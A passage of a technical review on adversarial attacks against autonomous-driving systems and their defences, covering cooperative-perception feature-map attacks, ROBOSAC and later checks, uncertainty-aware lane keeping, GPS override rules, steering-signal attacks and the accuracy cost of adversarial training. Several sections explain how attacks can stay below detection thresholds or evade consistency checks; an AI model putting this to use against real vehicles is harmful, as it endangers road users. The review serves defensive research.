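Sahu and colleagues leave the car's response to an alarm for future work, but suggest a backup controller that could, for example, park the car safely. It is hard to judge how good the detector has to be until someone specifies that response. If an alarm makes the car brake hard, a false alarm may cause a rear-end collision, a risk Cao and colleagues raise for emergency stops in general. Too much caution can also keep a car from finishing its route. Even with no attack and no alarms, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

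The false alarm rate has to be extremely low because the detector makes 20 decisions a second. CyberDet mislabelled 2.5% of the benign samples, which would mean a false alarm every two seconds. AD² made no errors in 1,780 samples, but at 95% confidence its true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per thousand hours of driving would require a rate of about 1 in 72 million frames, and proving that would take over 200 million clean frames without an error.

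Attacks are also rare, so even a detector that is excellent by research standards could raise almost nothing but false alarms. If one drive in 100,000 is under attack and the detector raises a false alarm on one drive in 1,000, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

Reacting only after three suspicious frames in a row removes isolated errors but delays the response by a tenth of a second. It also lets through an attack on every eleventh frame, which cut Transfuser's score to between 22 and 60. Counting suspicious frames over a longer window would catch such an attack, but more slowly. Whatever the threshold, an attacker who only wants to stop the car can trigger the alarm.

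### Feature maps from other vehicles

In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles share sensor information so that each can see around obstacles. They can transmit raw LiDAR points, bounding boxes around detected objects, or the intermediate feature maps that their networks compute from the sensor data. According to *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), feature maps are the dominant choice because they balance accuracy against bandwidth. The receiving car merges these maps with its own and decodes the result into bounding boxes.

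This removes most of the objections to noise at an interface. An outsider can now supply feature vectors without breaking into the victim's computer. As with messages inside a car, signatures don't help, because a malicious participant has a valid identity. White-box access is a reasonable assumption, since all the vehicles usually run the same network and the attacker owns a copy. But the attacker still has less than 50 milliseconds per frame to compute the noise and cannot see what the other vehicles are sending at that moment.

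### ROBOSAC step by step

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC, the best-known defence. It assumes that data from honest vehicles should add to what a car sees on its own without contradicting most of it. For each frame, the car follows these steps:

1. Detect objects using only its own sensors.
2. Pick s of the other vehicles at random, merge their feature maps with its own and detect objects again.
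3. Match the two sets of boxes and measure how well they overlap.
4. If the overlap is good enough, accept the joint result. Otherwise, pick another random group.
5. After N failed attempts, ignore the other vehicles and use its own detections.

If a fraction η of the vehicles are attackers, the chance of finding at least one clean group is

$$P=1-\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]^N$$

For η = 0.2 and groups of three, a random group is clean with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, and seven attempts give a 99% chance of success. This slightly overstates the chance because the formula treats each vehicle in a group as an independent pick. With five other vehicles, one of them an attacker, only 4 of the 10 possible groups of three are clean, so seven attempts succeed 97% of the time. For groups of four and nine attempts, the formula gives 99%, the exact probability is 87%, and the success rate in the experiment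 was 89%.

The fraction of collaborating vehicles that are attackers, η, may be unknown. ROBOSAC can estimate it by first including every vehicle and then trying smaller groups, but it assumes that η stays fixed.

Li and colleagues compared ROBOSAC with adversarial training on a simulated intersection with six vehicles, one of them an attacker. The scores are average precision in percent.

| Situation | Defence | Score |
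|---|---|---|
| No attack, all vehicles share | None | 81.8 |
| Own sensors only | – | 64.1 |
| PGD attack | None | 44.2 |
| PGD attack | Adversarial training on PGD | 75.6 |
| PGD attack | ROBOSAC | 77.9 |
| C&W attack | Adversarial training on PGD | 43.2 |
| C&W attack | ROBOSAC | 74.5 |

The adversarially trained network did about as well as ROBOSAC against the attack it had trained on. The 2.3-point gap between them means little because the test used only one scene of 100 frames. However, the trained network did much worse against C&W than a car that ignored the other vehicles. ROBOSAC doesn't depend on the type of noise, only on whether the noise visibly changes the detections. The comparison would be fairer if the network had trained on several attacks, and it doesn't show whether the two defences work better together.

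ROBOSAC also adds to detection time while the car is driving. Detection took 17 milliseconds with the car's own data and 27 for each group it tried. That allows about seven attempts per frame at the dataset's five frames per second, but only three at ten frames per second and one at twenty. The car found a clean group in 77% of frames with three attempts and in 45% with one. Even one attempt gave better detection than the car's own sensors. If the same vehicles stay together, the car can remember which ones to ignore, and the extra time nearly disappears.

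Later methods reduce the number of attempts. *CP-Guard* (2024) needs no estimate of how many vehicles are malicious. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) reports that its method averages 2.5 checks per frame. Its worst cases averaged 5.0 checks, compared with 30.3 for ROBOSAC.

Other defences examine the feature maps themselves. According to *GLST* (2026), LUCIA gives less weight to vehicles whose features differ from those of the other vehicles. *CP-Guard+* (2025) trains a network to recognise malicious feature maps, but *CP-uniGuard* (2025) argues that this training requires examples from real attackers, which are hard to collect. *GLST* argues that a defence that uses only one kind of evidence may fail when several attackers cooperate and imitate normal features.

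### Small lies that pass the check

The ROBOSAC paper warned in 2023 that an attack with subtle effects on the output might get past ROBOSAC; its researchers knew of no such attack then, but such attacks now exist. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, tested four defences on simulated traffic. In one of them, CAD, vehicles also exchange maps of which areas they see as free, occupied or unknown, and the defence checks these maps for conflicts. The table shows each defence's success rate.

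| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with no particular target | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a false vehicle | 12.0% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 83.5% |
| Remove a real vehicle | 14.2% | 21.4% | 15.0% | 90.1% |
| Add a false vehicle, adaptive | 14.8% | 17.2% | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| Remove a real vehicle, adaptive | 12.2% | 21.3% | 14.2% | 78.2% |

The first row resembles the test in which ROBOSAC did well. Untargeted noise fills the scene with false boxes, so any comparison detects it. An attack that adds or removes one vehicle barely changes the overall overlap, so the first three defences stop few such attacks.

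CAD does much better until attackers adapt to it. Tao and colleagues' adaptive attack uses the maps that vehicles share for the defence to find places that no vehicle can see well, and puts the false vehicle there. Removing a real vehicle is harder to hide because another vehicle can usually still see it.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's attack shifts the detected position of a real vehicle by at most half a metre per frame, without adding or removing any objects. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks, partly because the attack's noise changes only about 50 of some 140,000 positions in the feature map, which barely affects a measure averaged over the whole map.

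A half-metre position error is enough because the later modules amplify it. The tracker follows the false positions, the predictor extends them into a lane change, and the planner brakes for a car that is staying in its lane. In closed-loop CARLA tests, shifting a vehicle's perceived position towards the victim's lane caused unwarranted braking in 75% of cases. Shifting an approaching vehicle's perceived position away from the lane raised the risk of a collision in 40% of cases. These cars had separate modules after perception, so the results may not carry over to a network like UniAD.

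Their own defence, PoseGuard, checks the features around individual objects that matter for the plan instead of the whole map. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. The car can respond to an alarm by ignoring the suspicious vehicle and relying on its own sensors, so it can tolerate a false-positive rate that would be too high if every alarm made it brake. It then loses the other vehicle's view around the corner, which matters at a blind junction but very little on an open road.

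The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends that developers treat consistency checks between vehicles as a core requirement. These checks stop crude attacks, but they have to tolerate the normal disagreement between vehicles that are not under attack, and a half-metre shift in a vehicle's apparent position falls within that tolerance. Adversarial training could complement the checks by using training noise that shifts individual vehicles by small distances in the received feature maps.

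## Planners and controllers that tolerate wrong inputs

A vehicle position that is wrong by half a metre can pass the cross-checks and reach the planner. Some defences are meant to limit how much wrong data can move the car after reaching the planner. In the toy chain of three modules, these defences lower the gain of the last modules.

### Passing uncertainty to the planner

If the perception module gives the planner an estimate of its error, the planner can rely less on doubtful data. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang et al., 2021) adds this to OpenPilot. When a road patch lowers the network's confidence in the lane lines, the original OpenPilot relies more on the network's predicted path, which the patch also shifts off course. The modified system responds cautiously instead.

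The modified system estimates two kinds of uncertainty at 192 points along the lane lines. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the input. The network outputs it as a standard deviation σ beside each predicted position μ, and learns it through the loss

$$L=\frac{\log\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where y is the true position. If the prediction is 0.5 m off, the loss is 10.2 for σ = 0.1 m but only −0.2 for σ = 0.5 m. If it is 0.05 m off, the two losses are −2.2 and −0.7, so the smaller σ is now better. Training therefore pushes σ towards the size of the network's actual errors.

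Model uncertainty is high for images unlike the training data. To estimate it, the system runs the network 20 times on the same frame, randomly switching off a fifth of the units in some layers each time, and measures how much the predictions differ. The sum of the two variances gives a total standard deviation for each point. When the overall confidence falls below a threshold, the system does the following:

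1. It takes the most confident perception output from the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds.
2. It moves both lane lines inwards by the total standard deviation. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the shifted lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a triangular safe area.
3. It averages the two shifted lines, with more weight on the more certain one, and blends the result with OpenPilot's usual path. The usual path counts for less when confidence is lower.
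4. It chooses a steering angle that keeps the car close to this path and away from the shifted lines, and brakes towards a minimum speed.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the threshold condition, so anyone who copies it literally gets the old behaviour exactly when confidence is low.

The weighting in step 3 can also pull the path away from the lane centre. Suppose the lane is 3.6 m wide and the left line is three times as uncertain as the right one. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the averaged path runs 0.9 m to the right of the centre. Jiao and colleagues count a car as out of its highway lane once it strays 0.735 m. A car that can rely only on its right line should stay half a lane's width away from it. The problem disappears if both lines are equally uncertain, and otherwise the blending and the controller's own costs reduce it.

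They tested the design in closed-loop simulations with the patch at three positions and four limits on how many of its pixels the attacker could alter. The original OpenPilot strayed 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways, while the modified one strayed 0.1 to 0.4 m and stayed in its lane in all twelve settings. The modifications reduced the deviation by 55% to 91%, with an average of 70%.

Another test used recorded video of a straight highway, with a simple motion model to move the car and adjust the images. The maximum deviation fell by about 67%, from more than 1.5 m. The recording fixed the car's speed, so braking can't explain this result. Better planning and steering apparently account for much of the benefit.

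The defence's weak point is its trigger, which depends on the network's confidence falling below a threshold. Jiao and colleagues tested only one type of attack, and its patches were not designed to keep confidence high. An attacker who knew about the defence could add that goal to the patch's loss while still bending the detected lane lines. If confidence stayed above the threshold, the car would follow the false lines. Snow or worn markings might also lower confidence and make the car brake with no attacker present. The modified system kept to the centre of the lane on the clean recording, but that recording was of a straight highway, which is an easy case.

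A proven limit on perception errors would be harder to manipulate than the network's own estimate. *Securing Autonomous Driving* (Yang, 2023) proposes combining robustness certification, which would provide such a limit, with control.

### Rules that overrule the network

A hand-written rule can use an input that an attack on the camera doesn't affect. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested road patches on three complete driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. Two of them, TCP and NEAT, predict waypoints, which a PID controller converts into steering. The controller computes its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The third, Rails, outputs driving commands directly.

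TCP and NEAT also compare the waypoints with the planned route. If the waypoints point too far from the next GPS target, the car steers towards the target instead.

The attacker in this study knows the parameters of the camera network but has no access to the controller or the rules. For each agent and location, the researchers collected camera images on several drives and computed a pattern to mislead the network across all of them. They designed some patches to stop the car. For TCP and NEAT, they also designed pairs of patches to steer the car into the opposite lane on a straight road or make it miss a right turn.

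| Attack | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping patch, all three agents | Car stops | Not tested |
| Steering patches, TCP | Car stays in its lane | Car leaves its lane |
| Steering patches, NEAT | Car stays in its lane | Car stays in its lane |
| Steering direction set by hand, TCP and NEAT | Car stays in its lane | Car leaves its lane |

The steering patches misled both networks. On the straight road, TCP's waypoints swung left, but the steering command didn't follow them. Once Wong and colleagues switched off the rules, the same patches pushed the car out of its lane.

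NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rules, probably because of its PID controller. It left the lane only when the researchers also replaced the network's chosen direction with a constant one. The controller therefore doesn't block every wrong direction, and stronger patches than those tested might have succeeded.

Wong and colleagues also analysed the routes in the Leaderboard's scenarios and concluded that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in Town 2, the simulated town where they ran their tests. The controller may still prevent attacks at the other locations. But an attacker can choose where to attack, so protection at 30% of locations leaves many alternatives.

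The rules gave no protection against stopping. TCP stopped in all three runs with the computed patch, but not with a patch of random noise. Overriding a stop would be risky, because the network may have detected a real obstacle. But stopping is not a fully safe failure, because a car that stops in moving traffic is still dangerous.

### What the GPS rules depend on

The attacker in these tests cannot alter GPS data. An attacker who could alter it could use the rule to steer the car. Suppose the next target is 10 m straight ahead and a false GPS reading places the car 2 m to the right of its true position. The target then appears to lie 11° to the left. If that angle exceeds the rule's threshold, the car ignores its correct waypoints and turns left. The attack on Apollo's positioning driver described earlier shows that false position data can come from inside the car as well as from an outside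 radio transmitter.

Even with accurate GPS, the rule could override a sensible swerve around a stopped van, because it compares the plan with the route and doesn't account for traffic. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS-based rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

An attacker who knew the rule could also keep the error below its threshold. If the threshold were 10°, for example, an error of 5° would not trigger the rule. At 8 m/s, that error would move the car about 0.7 m sideways in one second unless something else corrected it. Wong and colleagues did not test such an attack, but they recommend that future studies consider attackers who know an agent's code and settings.

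### Harm to a module and harm to the car

Module-level scores can exaggerate the danger of an attack. The steering patches would have counted as successful attacks in a test of TCP's network alone, but in the complete agent they did not change the lane the car kept until the researchers removed the rules.

A module's score can hide the harm an error causes. Moving one vehicle's detected position by half a metre barely changes a detector's score, but in the cooperative-perception tests it made cars brake for no reason. A score for the whole system includes the effects of later modules, which may suppress an error or amplify it. Dinashi reported both kinds of measure for the lane-keeping pipeline: the steering error on recorded data, and the attack success rate and time to failure in closed loop.

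This distinction also affects how to read the attack on UniAD, in which noise at several interfaces raised the planning error to 5.37 m. If most of that error is sideways, a route check like TCP's might well reject the plan, but a sideways error of half a metre would be more likely to pass. An attacker facing such a check would look for the most harmful error that passes, which need not be the one with the highest L2 value. Adversarial training could use the same target, so that the planner is trained on errors that the rest of the car wouldn't catch.

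Module-level results remain useful because the other safeguards are not always available. In a tunnel, for example, a car may lose its GPS signal and depend much more on the network. Reporting results with and without the rules, as Wong and colleagues do, shows how much safety the network and the rules each provide. Their study covers only two locations, and its agents were published in 2021 and 2022, so it can't show how often rules would save a newer system.

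### Steering commands under attack

No defence in perception or planning can remove an error that enters after the planner has finished. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, studied an attacker who adds a small value to the steering adjustment. With δ for the added value, Δa for the driving agent's own adjustment and a for the resulting command, the update every 0.1 seconds is

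$$a_t=0.1\,(\Delta a_t+\delta_t)+0.9\,a_{t-1},\qquad |\delta_t|\le\epsilon$$

Both adjustments are on a scale from −1 to 1. With ε = 1, one step can change the command by at most 0.1, but the effect accumulates. If the attacker holds δ at 1 and the agent does nothing, the false steering reaches 41% of the maximum after five steps and 65% after ten. The agent can counter this by steering the other way or by braking, since the attacker cannot affect the throttle or brakes.

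The attacker doesn't know the agent's parameters. It trains by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) against a copy of the agent in a simulator. It then acts only during lane changes and overtaking, when a small deviation can cause a side collision. It recognises these moments using either its own camera or a motion sensor hidden in the car.

*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, suggests that someone could fit the equipment during maintenance and disturb the steering signal with electromagnetic interference. This partly answers the objection that an attacker with access to the car would simply take over the steering, because interference may be able to bias a signal without replacing it. The attack is still much harder than placing a patch on a road.

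The 2025 study compares three kinds of agent on a simulated freeway, where the car has to overtake six slower vehicles. Without an attack, all three completed 30 test runs with no collision.

| Agent | What determines its steering | Small budgets | Large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | A feedback controller that follows planned waypoints | Follows the path closely | Very vulnerable |
| End-to-end | A network that reads camera images | Less precise | More resilient |
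| Feature-fused | A network that reads eight values from other modules | Stable | Degrades sharply above a threshold |

The modular agent behaves as one would expect from feedback control. Suppose, as a simplification, that a controller adjusts the steering by 2 units for every metre the car is off its path, up to a maximum of 1. The controller cancels a constant disturbance of 0.25 once the car is 0.125 m off the path. It cancels a disturbance of 1 only at 0.5 m, where its correction reaches the maximum. In a narrow gap between vehicles, the car may hit something before it is that far off its path.

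The finding that end-to-end agents cope better with strong attacks is less certain, because two results from Wu and colleagues' 2023 tests favour the modular design. Successful attacks began to dominate at an average disturbance of about 0.6 for the modular agent, compared with 0.5 for the end-to-end one. They also took longer against the modular agent, averaging 1.14 seconds rather than 0.87.

The later paper mainly measures deviation from the path, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a car can stray far without hitting anything. The freeway task and the agents also differ between the papers.

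### Why adversarial fine-tuning overfitted

In 2023, Wu and colleagues retrained the end-to-end agent while the camera-based attacker disturbed its steering. They varied the attack budget at random between 0 and 1 to teach the agent to handle attacks of different strengths. The retrained agent drove better under attack but worse without one, which they attribute to overfitting on the attacked cases. Changing the mix of attacked and ordinary drives reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

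Varying the budget changes how hard the attacker pushes, but not when or in which direction it tends to push. An agent could therefore learn to counter-steer at the usual moments, such as halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre. This would help against the familiar attacker, but would steer the car off its path when there is no attack. This is a plausible explanation for the overfitting, though the published comparison doesn't test it directly.

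The researchers then tried a progressive neural network, which keeps one part for ordinary driving and adds another for attacks. This preserved what the agent had learned about ordinary driving and worked better under attack than fine-tuning. The method still required knowing the attacker's strategy in advance. The second part might not have learned to handle a different attacker, such as one that pushes briefly in alternating directions.

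### The path correction system

The 2025 defence by Wu and colleagues keeps the modular agent's feedback controller, which already handles weak disturbances well, and adds a second control loop. This loop is a network trained by reinforcement learning under attack, and it supplies extra steering corrections. A detector activates the loop only when it finds signs of an attack.

The detector uses a kinematic model, which predicts how the car should move at a given speed and steering angle. If someone alters the steering after the controller issues its command, the car's actual motion no longer matches the prediction.

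According to the paper's abstract, the correction system reduced deviation from the path by 78% during attacks. The list of contributions gives the figure as "up to" 78%, so it is probably the best case rather than an average. A smaller deviation also doesn't imply proportionally fewer collisions. If the next vehicle is 0.3 m away, a reduction from 2 m to 0.44 m still ends in a crash.

In ordinary driving, the extra loop should stay off unless the detector raises a false alarm. With the loop off, the car should drive like the unmodified modular agent, which had 30 collision-free runs. A gust of wind or a slippery road can cause a false alarm by making the car move differently from the model's prediction. The detector would then activate a network trained to counter an attacker, and the car would make unnecessary steering corrections. Wu and colleagues treat the choice of detection threshold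 as a trade-off with passenger comfort.

Missed attacks also matter. Wu and colleagues describe a common type of detector that averages the squared prediction error over a time window. Suppose the window is ten steps of 0.1 seconds each and the threshold is 0.04. A steady error of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the sum at each step, so the average crosses the threshold after five steps, or half a second. With a steady error of 0.19, the average never rises above 0.0361, so the detector misses the attack however long it lasts.

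The feedback controller can absorb many of the attacks that are too weak for the detector to notice. The dangerous attacks are strong enough to defeat the controller but too weak or too brief for the detector to catch. In the 2023 tests, the fastest successful attack on the modular agent took 0.9 seconds, so half a second of detection would leave only 0.4 seconds for the correction.

Other controllers try to work around corrupted data. *Adaptive Resilient Control for Autonomous Vehicles Steering System* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines online learning with a predictive controller that allows for uncertainty. *Signal Reconstruction and Memory Feedback Control for Path Tracking under Penetrative Cyber-attacks* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects attacks on the sensors and reconstructs the corrupted signals before the controller uses them.

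*ASGARD* (2026) defends drones with a small network between the controller and the motors. The network adjusts every outgoing command, so the corrections never need to be switched on. During training, a "teacher" network receives information about the attack. A "student" network learns from it to work with only the recent history of the drone's physical state, which is all that is available in flight.

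With one of four commands corrupted, the drones completed 95% of their missions, compared with 40% for an ordinary learned controller and 50% for the best earlier defence. With all four corrupted, they completed 67%, while the other two controllers failed every time. The method also withstood attacks on commands that were not corrupted during training, where the fine-tuned driving agent would probably struggle.

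These results may not transfer to a car, which can have less than a second to recover when it is overtaking another vehicle. The survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) says that the tight loop between perception, planning and control leaves little opportunity to recover once an attack has begun. It also describes the effect of such attacks on real vehicles as uncertain, because researchers have barely studied whether an attacker could compute the disturbances in time.

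## What hardening costs in clean driving

Nearly all driving happens without an attacker, so a defence that makes ordinary driving slightly worse can do more harm than good. MA2T raised UniAD's planning error on clean data by 0.20 m, and RobustTraj raised AgentFormer's forecasting error by 0.05 m. Researchers who study image classifiers disagree about whether such losses in clean performance are unavoidable or result from current training methods.

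### Giving up weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1, from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

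With 10,000 weak clues and η = 0.03, the sign of any one clue is right only 51% of the time. The average of all the clues has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak clues.

If an attacker can change every clue by up to 0.06, shifting each weak clue towards the wrong label moves their average to −0.03y, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong clue, whose size is 1. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

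No way of combining the clues avoids this. Suppose a classifier is wrong on only 1% of clean data. It must then be right in at least four-fifths of the 5% of cases where the strong clue is wrong, so it follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one. An attacker can create the same disagreement whenever the strong clue is right, which limits accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution.

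A driving network may well use clues like these. It might locate the edge of a lane from hundreds of faint differences in road texture, and adversarial training would teach it to ignore them.

In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when the set was large. With little data, the perturbed images act as extra training examples. This may be why adversarial training slightly raised PointPillars' clean score in tests by Darabi and colleagues.

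### TRADES: a weight for robustness

A classifier can fail under attack on inputs that it already gets wrong, or on inputs that it gets right until someone adds noise. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give each kind of failure its own term in the training objective. Their method, TRADES, minimizes the following, averaged over the training examples:

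$$L(f_\theta(x),\,y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta))$$

The accuracy term, on the left, rewards correct outputs on clean data. The noise term penalises any change noise causes in the output, whether or not the original output was correct. PGD starts its search for this noise from a tiny random shift, because at the clean input the original and perturbed outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

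The developer chooses the weight 1/λ. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an attack of about 8 brightness levels, and on handwritten digits.

| 1/λ | Photographs, clean | Photographs, attacked | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
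| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On the photographs, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On the digits, raising the weight across the whole range reduced clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

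A driving version could compare the path planned from clean data with the path planned from noisy data. MA2T's objective has no weight on such a comparison, so adding one would let a developer choose how much clean performance to give up. The noise would come from the network's own clean output, which would remove the leak suspected in VAD's results. The noise term needs no correct answers, so training could also use unlabelled recordings.

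### Is the cost necessary?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ in some pixel by at least 0.21 of the brightness range, while attackers in these experiments can usually change each pixel by at most 0.031 of that range.

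If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class containing the possible image nearest to it. Noise smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". In Tsipras and colleagues' example, however, the classes overlap because the weak clues can take any value.

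The measured distances are weaker evidence than they look. Two random examples from the overlapping distribution, with its 10,000 weak clues, will almost certainly differ in at least one clue by more than 3, which is fifty times the attacker's budget of 0.06. So a finite sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is provable for that distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual images, not the full distribution.

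Their training experiments are stronger evidence. One adversarially trained network classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. It could evidently be accurate on both clean and attacked versions of images it had seen, but failed to generalise to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this problem. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both scores also rose on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy stayed about seven points below that of an ordinarily trained network.

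Much more data and computation closed most of that gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.71% under AutoAttack, after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The most robust TRADES network of 2019 scored 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under a weaker attack. Since both scores rose, the 2019 networks can't have been at an unavoidable limit. Some clean accuracy is still lost, since ordinary training easily exceeds 96% on this dataset (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, 2022).

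Enlarging the network isn't enough by itself. The 2024 scaling study found that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it, and a network with 79 million did slightly better. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found the opposite problem in networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, where more data helped less unless the network also grew. Driving developers would struggle to copy this approach in any case, because a synthetic training example for UniAD needs six consistent camera views and a sensible path for the car, rather than one small picture.

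### The Lechner studies

The best-known warning against adversarial training in robotics is *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021). The study's robot follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises the hand gestures that start and stop the robot, and another converts LiDAR scans into movement commands.

The researchers trained the gesture network with FGSM noise of 1 or 2 brightness levels. Over seven test scenarios, misread gestures wrongly started or stopped the robot twice after ordinary training, twice after training with 1 level of noise and 18 times after training with 2 levels. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers, so the earlier ones couldn't learn to suppress the noise. This probably led to more errors than necessary.

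The LiDAR network was trained to follow a rule instead of to resist small noise: the robot must never drive forward if something is within 20 cm. The mildest version of the rule applies when three neighbouring rays detect the obstacle, and stricter versions need only one ray. Training used a calculated upper limit on the network's error, so the rule came with a guarantee. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while the three hardened versions completed five, four and none, from mildest to strictest. But the ordinary network could be fooled into driving at a large object 10 cm away.

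The two milder hardened versions failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% with ordinary training to 76.8% with the mildest rule, but this average doesn't show that the robot would get stuck in a narrow hallway.

In the 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They evaluated 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions and adversarial weight perturbation, which adds harmful noise to a network's parameters during training. In the driving task, a network steered a simulated car by predicting the curvature of the road from a camera image. The perturbations allowed in training ranged from 0 to 8 brightness levels.

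Each model drove 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons of its training data, and 200 in autumn or at night. Most models with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without crashing, defined as leaving the road. A larger network and a vision transformer tolerated heavy adversarial training best, but no model drove safely at the larger budgets. None of the hardened models could handle autumn and night conditions.

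This is strong evidence that hardening worsens clean closed-loop driving, at least for small networks (the largest had 7.7 million parameters). The simulated drives apparently included no attacks, so they provide little evidence about how much hardening helps against them. The gesture task measured both effects, using new recordings for the clean test and an iterated form of FGSM with a perturbation budget of 8 for the attack.

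| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, budget 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-101, budget 8 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| ViT-Small, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, budget 8, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Their table contradicts this if the gain is measured against ordinary training, since ResNet-50 lost 25 points on clean data and gained 75 under attack. The claim makes more sense if it compares the damage from adversarial training with the single-digit improvements from the newer techniques.

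After hardening, ResNet-101's output no longer seems to depend on its input. Its score on the clean test is almost exactly the 41.4% it would get by always answering "idle". Cao and colleagues saw the same failure in their digit model.

ViT-Large is the exception to the paper's pessimistic conclusions. Hardening raised its accuracy under attack by 69 points and its clean accuracy by 3, though the 3-point gain is within the variation between training runs. The hardened network still scored about five points below the best ordinary network on clean data. Its accuracy under attack can exceed its clean accuracy because the attacked images came from the original recordings and the clean ones from a new, harder set.

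In the LiDAR task, under the strictest rule, increasing the model's size from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised accuracy only from 51.8% to 53.9%. The loss of accuracy is therefore more likely to come from the rule itself, or from an overcautious upper limit on the error, than from a lack of capacity.

### Do pretrained vision-language models avoid the trade?

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned six pretrained vision-language models to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and find vehicles. They compared these models with conventional networks under three physical attacks: shadows on signs, patches on the road and camouflage on cars.

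The conventional networks behaved much as Lechner and colleagues would predict. Shadows cut a small vision transformer's sign-recognition accuracy from 96% to 23%. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 60% but lowered its clean accuracy to 68%.

Without adversarial training, the vision-language models lost much less under attack. The losses in the paper's table average 8.7 points over the six models and three tasks, slightly more than the "under 8%" in the abstract. Adversarial training changed the clean and attacked scores of the two models it was tested on, NVILA and Qwen-VL, by at most 3 points. On this evidence, it barely reduces such models' clean performance but adds little protection against attacks.

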